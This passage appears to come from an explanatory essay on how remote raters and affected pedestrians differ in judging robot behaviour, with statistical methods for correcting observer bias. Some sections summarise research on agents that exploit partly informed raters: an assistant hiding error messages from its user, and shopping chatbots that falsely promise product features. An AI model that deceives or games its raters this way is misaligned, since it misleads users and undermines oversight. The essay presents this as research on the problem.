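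Observers may be biased towards behaviour that looks good. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of robot animations, each with its task score displayed above it. For some pairs, most volunteers chose the lower-scoring animation because the robot in the other looked clumsy or indirect. The paper treats this as a reason to ask people instead of relying on a formula, which is sensible if the movement has to look right. But someone waiting for a robot to fetch her medicine may not care how clumsy it looks.

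### Why more raters do not remove the gap

If a company doubts its remote ratings, buying more of them will reduce random error but won't shrink any consistent difference between the raters and the affected people.

Suppose a researcher uses the average of *n* video ratings to estimate how uncomfortable people in the room would be. If the raters answer independently, then

expected squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*n*

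This time *b* is the bias, or how far the average would be from the in-person average even with unlimited video raters, and *s* is the standard deviation of individual ratings. As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first doesn't change.

In Tsoi and colleagues' art task, people who watched the real robot rated it as causing 0.35 points less discomfort than people who took part did. Each group's average came from 40 people and had a standard error of 0.13, so the standard deviation was 0.13 × √40, or about 0.82. The table shows the expected squared error in estimating the average discomfort of people who take part, if the true gap is 0.35.

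| Number of ratings | Video | In person |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.235 | 0.113 |
| 40 | 0.139 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.123 | 0.001 |

The error from video ratings can't fall below 0.35², or about 0.12, no matter how many there are. Six in-person ratings already have a lower error.

This figure depends heavily on the size of the gap, whose 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.72. If the true gap were 0.7, two in-person ratings would be enough to beat an unlimited number from video. If the gap were 0.1, beating them would take 68 in-person ratings, and if there were no gap, a video rating would be worth as much as one in person.

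The calculation also assumes that the people in the room are a random sample of those whose comfort matters. Six volunteers who answered a flyer are unlikely to include a wheelchair user, so their average could also be biased.

When observers' ratings differ from those of affected people, a comparison of two behaviours is biased by how much that gap differs between them. If watching on video lowers discomfort ratings by 0.35 for both a close pass and a wide one, the comparison is unbiased and adding raters makes it more accurate. If it lowers them only for the close pass, the comparison is off by 0.35 no matter how many raters there are.

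The same problem affects preference comparisons. If observers choose the close pass 69% of the time, 100 answers estimate that figure to within about 9 percentage points, and 10,000 answers to within about 1. The extra answers make the company more confident about what observers prefer, even if pedestrians prefer the opposite.

### Three robots trained on three views

The virtual reality study by de Heuvel and colleagues covered every step from watching clips to training robots, and varied how people watched. A simulated robot drove around obstacles near a person who stood still. The researchers generated 500 pairs of routes, each pair with the same start and goal, and removed routes with collisions or loops.

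Each of the 31 participants judged 25 of these pairs in each of three interfaces, presented in random order: a virtual reality headset, first-person video and overhead video. This gave 2,325 answers in total. In the headset and the first-person video, participants saw the robot from the position of the person standing in the scene. The overhead video showed that person as a wooden mannequin. Participants could not replay the routes and had to choose one from each pair.

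People chose the same route in virtual reality and overhead video 69.2% of the time, in virtual reality and first-person video 68.6% of the time, and in overhead and first-person video 67.0% of the time. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that people's preferences change between interfaces.

The figures don't establish this, because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same interface. If people had stable preferences and reported them correctly 81% of the time, two answers would agree 0.81² + 0.19² = 69% of the time even if the interface had no effect. That much noise is plausible, since people judging chatbot replies agreed with themselves 68% of the time, though routes may be easier or harder to judge. Noise alone would also make all three figures about equal, as they are.

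The researchers also point to the large variation between participants, but with only 25 pairs each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 9.6 for virtual reality and overhead video. It was 14.2 for the two kinds of video, more than chance would explain, so some people may have been more sensitive than others to that change.

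The cases in which people switched are better evidence for an effect. With either kind of video, people tended to switch to shorter and straighter routes than they had chosen in virtual reality, and these sometimes took the robot closer to the person. Random mistakes would not consistently favor one kind of route. However, the researchers did not run significance tests on these differences, because they had not controlled how the routes in each pair differed.

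They then fitted a separate reward model to each interface's 775 answers and trained a robot with each one. The learned reward had a weight of 20%, and an ordinary reward for reaching the goal quickly without collisions or jerky movements had the other 80%. A fourth robot trained on the ordinary reward alone. The table shows averages over 1,000 test trips.

| Result | Virtual reality | First-person video | Overhead video | No preferences |
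|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.28 m | 1.20 m | 1.25 m |
| Length of route | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m | 4.9 m |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 11.0 s | 9.7 s | 9.8 s |
| Trips ending in a collision | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

The robot trained on overhead judgments came 13 centimetres closer to the person than the one trained in virtual reality. It also came 5 centimetres closer than the robot that had learned nothing from people, while both robots trained from the person's viewpoint kept further away. One would expect this if a close pass looks less uncomfortable from above.

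But the paper reports training only one robot for each interface. Training starts from random settings and involves random exploration, so two runs with identical answers can produce different robots. The 1,000 test trips measure precisely how each finished robot drives, but they don't show how much a second robot trained on the same answers would differ.

Other researchers repeat the training to measure how much the results vary. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports averages over five runs. For one simulated walking robot trained on human answers, the average score was 59.4, with a standard deviation of 8.8. The method and task were different, so this result doesn't show how much passing distances would vary. But if the standard deviation of those distances between runs were just 5 centimetres, the distances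 for two robots trained on the same answers would differ by 13 centimetres or more about 7% of the time.

The collision rates are even less informative. De Heuvel and colleagues say that the robot trained on first-person video prioritises safety, partly because it had the fewest collisions. But the largest difference between any two robots was 0.9 percentage points, and 1,000 trips leave a margin of error of about 2 points on such a difference, even for these particular robots.

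So the study shows how a camera angle could affect the way a robot drives, but it doesn't show that it did. Training five or ten robots per interface would answer much of that question without requiring more volunteers.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

An overhead clip leaves out the pedestrian's viewpoint, and it may also lack sound or end before anyone reacts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when an agent learns from raters who see only part of what it did.

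In their model, a rater who can't see everything forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the clip by its expected value under that belief. The usual training method treats the rating as a judgment of what really happened, so the agent learns to do whatever looks best to the rater.

Suppose a delivery robot gets stuck behind a group of people and can either wait or sound its horn until they move. Raters value waiting at 2, using the horn at −3, and the group moving aside unprompted at 5. In a silent clip, they can't tell whether the group moved because of the horn or unprompted. If they think there is an 80% chance that nobody sounded a horn, they value the clip at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−3) = 3.4. This is more than the 2 they give for waiting, so the robot learns to use its horn. It would learn to wait only if the raters thought the chance of a horn was above 37.5%.

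Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent earns more reward by behaving in a way that raters overestimate, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. In one of their examples, a software assistant learns to hide error messages from the log that its user reads.

The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent gives up something of value to avoid being underestimated. For instance, an assistant might fill the log with details the user would rather not read, because the user would otherwise suspect it of skipping the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if what raters see depends only on what happened, not on chance, an agent that learns the best-looking behaviour instead of the best behaviour must show at least one of these faults.

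Accounting for the raters' beliefs when fitting the reward model can solve this problem, but sometimes even perfect knowledge of those beliefs is not enough. In the horn example, we can infer from the answers only that the silent clip is worth 3.4. This is consistent with values of 5 for moving unprompted and −3 for the horn, but also with values of 3 and 5, which would make the horn the best option. We could not distinguish these possibilities with any number of silent clips, but we could with a few clips that have sound.

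Lang and colleagues tested the remedy in four versions of two small software tasks, with a simulated rater. The usual method never found the best behaviour. The corrected method found it three times, but the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

Their theory assumes a rater who calculates expected values and follows the Bradley-Terry formula. They admit this assumption is unrealistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The corrected method also requires the engineer to know what raters believe about everything that might have happened.

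Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make this last requirement more realistic. People watching a real robot notice a few features, such as whether it came close or slowed down, rather than assigning probabilities to every possible sequence of events. The engineer would therefore model which features the rater believes were present and apply the rater's judgment to those.

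In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters sometimes approved when the hand was only between the ball and the camera, because on video it seemed to be holding the ball. An engineer who knew that the raters believed this could reward the robot for grasping and not for hovering. Similarly, if raters watching from overhead mistake a half-metre gap for a full metre, their approval is evidence that a metre is acceptable.

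Engineers don't have a list of the features that raters use, so Lang and Forré suggest getting a substitute for the list from a large AI model whose internal concepts include those features. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. It also assumes that an event's value is a weighted sum of its features. That may be too simple for the pavement, where a horn might be worse for someone who is already boxed in.

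Neither paper deals with raters whose values differ from those of the people affected. The theory does cover mistakes about how an encounter feels, since a pedestrian's fright could count as something raters fail to see. But a rater might see that the pedestrian is frightened and still think getting dinner sooner is worth it. A better model of the rater's beliefs would only reproduce that judgment more accurately.

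### Rating after the consequences

A rater who has seen everything that has happened so far can also be wrong about what will follow. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with chatbots that help people shop. A customer who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, has to ask the chatbot which products have it. A chatbot that learns from ratings given right after the conversation can get high ratings by promising a feature that the product lacks.

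The researchers first used a language model as the customer. They scored a purchase −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was higher the closer the price was to that of the cheapest suitable product, up to 1. Buying nothing scored 0. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' purchases averaged −0.71.

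In the alternative method, called hindsight simulation, the simulated customer learned whether the product met the requirement before rating the chatbot. Satisfaction was lower after this training, at 0.41, but the purchases improved to 0.18.

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, with half using each one. Everybody rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everybody rated the chatbot again.

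| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a company using them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. These raters were participants, and they still misjudged the chatbot until they knew the result. Taking part doesn't help much if the important consequences come later. However, their stake was small, because nobody bought a television and "hindsight" meant reading a message about whether the product was suitable.

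Liang and colleagues distinguish their shoppers' difficulty in predicting an outcome from the problem in Lang and colleagues' earlier theory, where raters didn't know what the agent had already done. The remedy also differs, because hindsight simulation gives raters more information instead of correcting their answers afterwards.

It relies on simulating the outcome separately from what the chatbot says. The chatbot gains nothing by lying about a television's features, because a false promise may raise the customer's hopes but doesn't change the simulated television. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When a smaller and less accurate model supplied the outcomes, the average value of purchases was 0.12 instead of 0.18.

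The simulation has to include the consequences that matter. The paper's mathematical argument assumes that later consequences count for less. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after the first 20 steps or so can make up only about a tenth of the total, so leaving it out makes little difference. Harms that are permanent or appear only much later don't fit this assumption.

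In one case, the chatbot trained with hindsight misled a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 one was suitable. Simulated customers learned whether their purchase met the requirement but not what the alternatives offered, so they had no reason to mark the chatbot down for an answer like this.

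This problem would be harder for the method on a pavement, because most of the consequences fall on someone other than the rater. A simulation of what happened after the clip could show the rater the pedestrian stepping into the road, or waiting until she was sure the robot had gone. He would still have to decide how much her trouble matters compared with a faster delivery.

The engineer would also need to know how pedestrians really react, and the shopping study gives only limited evidence that simulated people behave like real ones. In all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked, the language model chose between two shops the same way as the majority of 30 people, but that result is consistent with a true match rate as low as about 70%. Choosing a shop is also easier to simulate than being startled. If the simulated pedestrians always step aside calmly, raters will keep approving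 of close passes.

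## Collecting feedback from the people an agent affects

A company that doubts its remote ratings can show raters something closer to the real encounter, or ask people who have just had one. A study that is closer to a real encounter on the street leaves fewer differences between the rater and the pedestrian, but it is usually slower and more expensive.

### From a better camera angle to a real encounter

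The easiest change is to film from the position of the person the robot approaches. This removes the difference in viewpoint, but the viewer still has nothing to do and nothing at stake. He also sees only what the camera is pointed at. A pedestrian reading her phone may miss the robot turning its head towards her, while everyone who watches the clip sees it turn.

People can take part in an interactive simulation by steering an avatar, but their impressions can differ from those they would form in person. When Tsoi and colleagues had people follow a robot, those who followed a simulated one thought it was better at reading human behaviour, feelings and thoughts than those who followed the real one did (2.60 against 2.11 on a five-point scale, *p* = 0.008). Tsoi and colleagues suggest this could be because the avatars behaved much more simply than real people. Steering with a keyboard also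 took more effort than walking (3.53 against 1.98 out of 7). The researchers generally recommend interactive simulation over video, but say video of the real robot may be better for keeping the workload down.

Virtual reality adds closeness, because a life-sized robot can pass within reach of the participant, but it has practical limits. Agrawal and colleagues had their virtual pedestrians walk at only 0.85 metres a second, at the slow end of normal walking, to reduce motion sickness. A simulated delay also has no real consequences, such as making the participant late for a train.

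Researchers can ask people about encounters that had real consequences for them by using an intercept survey, which means stopping people in a public place just after they have met the robot. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2022), in *Findings From A Qualitative Field Study with An Autonomous Robot in Public*, put a cleaning robot to work in a railway station, filmed its encounters with pedestrians, and used questionnaires to measure how much pedestrians trusted and accepted it. Most people noticed the robot, about a third ignored it, and one in four changed their speed or path to avoid it.

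If the same proportion of survey respondents had to avoid the robot, only about 50 of 200 answers would come from them. Researchers should therefore note who had to move and report those answers separately.

A passer-by can judge only the encounter she had. Agrawal and colleagues point out that intercept surveys have not yet compared different ways for a robot to move. Researchers could make that comparison by having the robot choose at random between a close pass and a wide one each time it meets somebody, within limits known to be safe. Otherwise, the robot would pass close mainly when the pavement was crowded, and researchers could mistake irritation at the crowd for irritation at the close pass.

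### A robot waiting at a door

*Vid2Real HRI* directly tests whether first-person clips can replace a real encounter. A four-legged robot walked up to a building and needed someone to press the button that opened the door. In one version it waited. In the others it turned its head towards the person and then the door, asked "Excuse me, can you open the door for me?", or did both.

The researchers recruited 420 people through Prolific and dropped 35 for incomplete answers or cheating. The other 385 watched all four versions in random order, imagining that they were the person in the video. They rated the robot's social intelligence, such as whether it noticed people and adapted to their actions. They also rated how much they agreed that the person in the video had responded as they would have. The researchers treated this rating as willingness to help.

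Another 26 people met the robot at the same door. Half met the version that only waited, and half met the one that turned its head and asked. They started where the camera had started and walked the same way, but could do whatever felt natural. A hidden researcher steered the robot to keep its behaviour close to what the videos showed. The ratings in the table are averages on five-point scales.

| Robot's behaviour | Social intelligence, online | Willingness to help, online | Social intelligence, in person | Opened the door |
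|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 3.15 | 3.37 | 3.43 | 1 of 13 |
| Turns its head | 3.60 | 3.70 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Asks | 3.61 | 4.28 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Turns its head and asks | 3.83 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 11 of 13 |

People at the door preferred the same version as the online viewers, by 0.52 points (*p* = 0.047) compared with 0.68 online. But the averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 1.05 points for the people at the door, so their real preference could be negligible or about 50% larger than the one measured online.

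What people did at the door is much stronger evidence. Eleven people helped the robot that asked and one helped the silent robot, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce, even in a study this small (*p* < 0.001). The exact rates are less certain. Between 55% and 98% of people could be willing to help the robot that asked, and up to 36% could be willing to help the silent one.

The videos seem to have made people look more willing to help the silent robot than they were. Viewers' willingness to help it averaged 3.37, above the middle of the scale, but only one person in 13 who met it opened the door. The two measures aren't equivalent, but a plausible reason for the gap is that most viewers had already seen another version, so many knew the robot needed the door opened. Someone who met it once, at a door, may not have realised it was waiting for help. An engineer who relied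 on the videos might have left out the spoken request and built a robot that waited a long time outside doors.

The in-person check compared only the two versions that viewers had rated furthest apart, which made agreement easy to find. It can't confirm the order of the other two. Online viewers rated turning the head and asking almost equally for social intelligence, but some people at the door heard the request without seeing the head turn. The gesture added nothing for them, so it might well do worse in person than on video.

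The researchers chose this pair because they calculated that 22 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty-two is too low. They took the effect size from viewers who had each rated all four versions, which removes the differences between generous and harsh raters. At the door, each person rated only one version, so those differences remained. The online averages are 0.93 standard deviations apart, so separate groups would need about 62 people in total for a 95% chance. With 26 people, the chance was about 60%. The researchers took the significant result as confirming their estimate of the sample size, but a study with a 60% chance of detecting a difference will still detect it more often than not.

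The people at the door were also younger than the online viewers (21 on average, compared with 38 or 39), and they had volunteered for a study. Someone who has agreed to walk past a robot is probably more patient with it than someone carrying shopping home.

### Correcting many ratings with a few

A company can collect thousands of remote ratings and a few dozen from pedestrians, then use the pedestrians' ratings to measure how far off the remote ones are.

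In an invented example, remote raters watch clips of 1,000 passes and score the pedestrian's discomfort from 1 to 7. Their average is 2.4. On 50 other passes, researchers ask the pedestrian straight afterwards, and remote raters score the clip too. The pedestrians' average for these passes is 3.3 and the remote raters' is 2.5, so the remote ratings are 0.8 points too low. Adding 0.8 to 2.4 gives a corrected estimate of 3.2. In general,

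estimate = *R* + *D*

variance = *u*²/*N* + *v*²/*n*

Here *R* is the average remote rating of the *N* passes that only remote raters scored, and *D* is the average difference, pedestrian minus remote, on the *n* passes that both groups scored. *u* is the standard deviation of the remote ratings, and *v* is the standard deviation of the differences.

Using only the pedestrians' ratings would give a variance of *w*²/*n*, where *w* is the standard deviation of those ratings. When *N* is large, *u*²/*N* is tiny, so the remote ratings help only if *v* is smaller than *w*. If both kinds of rating have the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ, then *v*² = 2*w*²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than *w*² only when ρ is above 0.5.

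Remote raters are useful if they can tell which passes bothered people, but not if they are only right on average. The size of a consistent bias doesn't matter, because it can be corrected. If raters always score discomfort two points too low, adding two points removes the error.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine-learning predictions. They note that survey statisticians already knew their formula for an average as the difference estimator. The confidence intervals are valid even if the predictions are poor, though they may then be wider than intervals based on the careful measurements alone.

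A later refinement largely avoids that drawback by multiplying every remote rating by a weight, λ, before calculating *R* and *D*. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the remote ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. In that paper, annotators supply the expensive ratings and software the cheap ones, whereas here annotators supply the cheap ones. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes how to choose the weight from the data and reports that the result is essentially never worse than with a weight of 0 or 1.

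The table shows the 95% margin of error in the invented example if both kinds of rating have a standard deviation of 1.2.

| Correlation between pedestrians and remote raters | Pedestrians only | Corrected remote average | Corrected, with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±0.33 | ±0.22 | ±0.21 |
| 0.5 | ±0.33 | ±0.34 | ±0.29 |
| 0.3 | ±0.33 | ±0.40 | ±0.32 |

If the correlation is 0.8, the remote ratings cut the margin by more than a third. If it is 0.3, using the simple correction is worse than ignoring the remote ratings, and even the best weight barely reduces the margin. A correlation this low is realistic, since Svikhnushina and Pu found 0.32 between the ratings of chatbot annotators and users. Having more raters score each clip would raise the correlation if the problem is noise in their ratings, but not if the clip leaves out whatever bothered the pedestrian.

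The method also assumes that the 50 passes are representative of the 1,000. If researchers survey people on a quiet Sunday and use their answers to correct ratings of rush-hour clips, the correction could be badly wrong.

A company choosing between two behaviours needs a separate correction for each, because a single correction can fix a shift in the overall level of the ratings but can't change their order. Suppose remote raters give close passes an average discomfort of 2.2 and wide ones 2.5, but pedestrians rate the close passes 1.2 points higher than the raters do and the wide ones only 0.3 points higher. The corrected averages are 3.4 and 2.8, so the wide pass is better. Adding the average correction of 0.75 to both would give 2.95 and 3.25, leaving the close pass ahead.

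Separate corrections require more pedestrians. Without remote ratings, researchers would need about 91 pedestrians per pass for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5-point difference between the two passes. With unlimited remote ratings and the best weight, they would need about 33 per pass if the correlation were 0.8, and 83 if it were 0.3. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for such calculations and warns that researchers who count predictions as if they were careful measurements will recruit too few people.

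### Designing the comparison

Pedestrians and remote raters have to judge the same behaviour. The best way to ensure this is to record each encounter that a pedestrian rates and show that recording to the remote raters. Tsoi and colleagues did this by pairing each viewer with one participant's session. Both groups should also answer an identically worded question.

Researchers also need some repeated judgments to estimate the noise ceiling. Remote raters can easily score some of the clips again a few days later. Repeated judgments are harder to get from pedestrians, because a robot startles someone less the second time. A laboratory volunteer can walk past the robot several times, with the repeats mixed among other passes, but a passer-by in the street can't have her first encounter again, and phoning her a week later would test her memory as much as her opinion. Researchers can instead split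 the passers-by's answers at random into two halves and check how closely the halves agree in ranking the behaviours.

To test for rank reversal, researchers need at least two behaviours and should predict in advance which pair matters. They should then estimate how strongly each group prefers one behaviour to the other. If viewers prefer the close pass by 0.4 points and pedestrians by 0.1, the groups may differ significantly, but a designer would make the same choice for both. For good evidence of a reversal, the confidence interval for one group's preference should be entirely above zero and the other's entirely below. A study that ranks ten behaviours will nearly always find that the groups order some adjacent behaviours differently, often by chance, so a long list of swaps is weak evidence of a reversal.

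Studies should record behaviour as well as questionnaire answers, because the ratings of the robot at the door did not show that almost nobody would help it if it was silent. Tsoi and colleagues used only questionnaires and suggest that later comparisons also measure behaviour, such as how much distance people keep. On a pavement, researchers could also record who stops, who turns back and who steps into the road. Two people should code some of the footage independently, since a small swerve is easy to miss or imagine.

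Researchers can also use footage to judge which way refusals are likely to bias the survey. If the people who declined had swerved more often than those who answered, the survey is probably too favourable to the robot. Researchers can't recover the missing opinions this way.

Finally, researchers should report results for users and bystanders separately. Suppose 90 customers rate a delivery service 6 out of 7, and 10 pedestrians rate it 2. The average is 5.6, which hides the pedestrians' low ratings. A single average gives more weight to whichever group answered more surveys, whether or not that group's preferences should count for more. Separate figures avoid this, though they don't settle whose preferences should count. Researchers should also report separate figures for wheelchair users and blind pedestrians. A random sample of a few dozen people may include none of them, so researchers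 should recruit them deliberately.

### Harm, consent and missing people

The most informative encounters are often the ones researchers shouldn't create. For example, nobody should drive a robot fast at a child to measure the child's fear. Woodzicka and LaFrance had an interviewer harass real job applicants who didn't know they were in a study. A robot company would have a hard time justifying anything similar, especially because it would profit from the results.

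Researchers can start with video and virtual reality, then test in person only the behaviours that look safe, at low speed and with someone ready to stop the robot. This protects people, but the evidence about the worst behaviours will then come mostly from observers. Where robots are already on the streets, companies can also learn from accidents and complaints without exposing anyone to more danger, though many people never complain.

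Getting consent is difficult because asking for it changes the encounter. A volunteer who has signed a form knows that a robot is coming and that someone is watching over her. A passer-by in a station reacts more naturally, but she never agreed to meet the robot and can agree to a questionnaire only afterwards. *Researching interactions between humans and machines* advises researchers who film in public to get permission from the authorities and tell people about the filming, for example with a notice. A notice helps, but people who have to pass the camera to reach the platform don't have much choice. Researchers could leave a clear route around the robot, delete footage on request, and avoid storing images of faces when they only need people's positions.

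An intercept survey also misses people who have stopped coming. If a robot frightened a blind man so badly that he now takes another street, the survey won't include him. People in a hurry are less likely to stop, though they may mind delays the most. A survey in one language excludes people who don't speak it. Researchers can recruit through disability organisations or write to every household near the route, but this costs more and still won't reach everyone.

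In-person research costs more than online research mostly because researchers have to find, schedule and supervise participants and keep a robot running, not because they pay participants more. Tsoi and colleagues paid laboratory participants $15 an hour and online participants the same rate, $5 for about 20 minutes.

Whether remote ratings save money also depends on the correlation. Suppose each one costs 50 cents, so the 1,050 in the invented example cost $525. With a correlation of 0.8 and the best weight, they are worth 78 extra pedestrian ratings, so they save money if a pedestrian's rating costs more than about $7. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth fewer than five, so they save money only if a pedestrian's rating costs over $110.

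Fieldwork can also turn up problems that remote raters never see in their clips because nobody thought to film them. *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* describes young children who "bullied" a robot by deliberately blocking its way, which led to research on how robots could recognise and avoid this behaviour.

### When to ask observers instead

Remote observers are the better choice for testing dangerous behaviour, or a robot that doesn't exist yet. They are also good for narrowing down a long list. A company with 50 ways for its robot to pass a pedestrian could have remote raters eliminate those that hit people or block the whole pavement, then test the best few in person. It should also test one or two that the raters merely disliked, because otherwise it won't find out whether pedestrians prefer them.

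For some questions, a field trial would need too many people to be practical. *Vid2Real HRI* calculates that it would take 6,902 people to detect a difference in social intelligence ratings between the robot that only turned its head and the one that only asked, if the difference were as small in person as on video. A company that cares about those ratings could rely on the video results or choose whichever version is cheaper to build. If it cares about whether the robot gets through the door, 26 people might be enough to learn something.

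If remote raters and affected people have agreed about a kind of behaviour in earlier checks, a company can reasonably rely on remote ratings for similar cases and check again when the robot or the setting changes. For example, their agreement about which direction a robot should approach a chair from supports using film to test another slow approach to a chair, but not a fast pass on a pavement.

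Observers can also see things that the affected person can't. A pedestrian with her back to a robot may not know that it braked ten centimetres from her heels. If a researcher asks her afterwards, she will truthfully say that she felt fine. A man watching a video of the encounter will say that the robot nearly hit her, and the engineer should take his report seriously.
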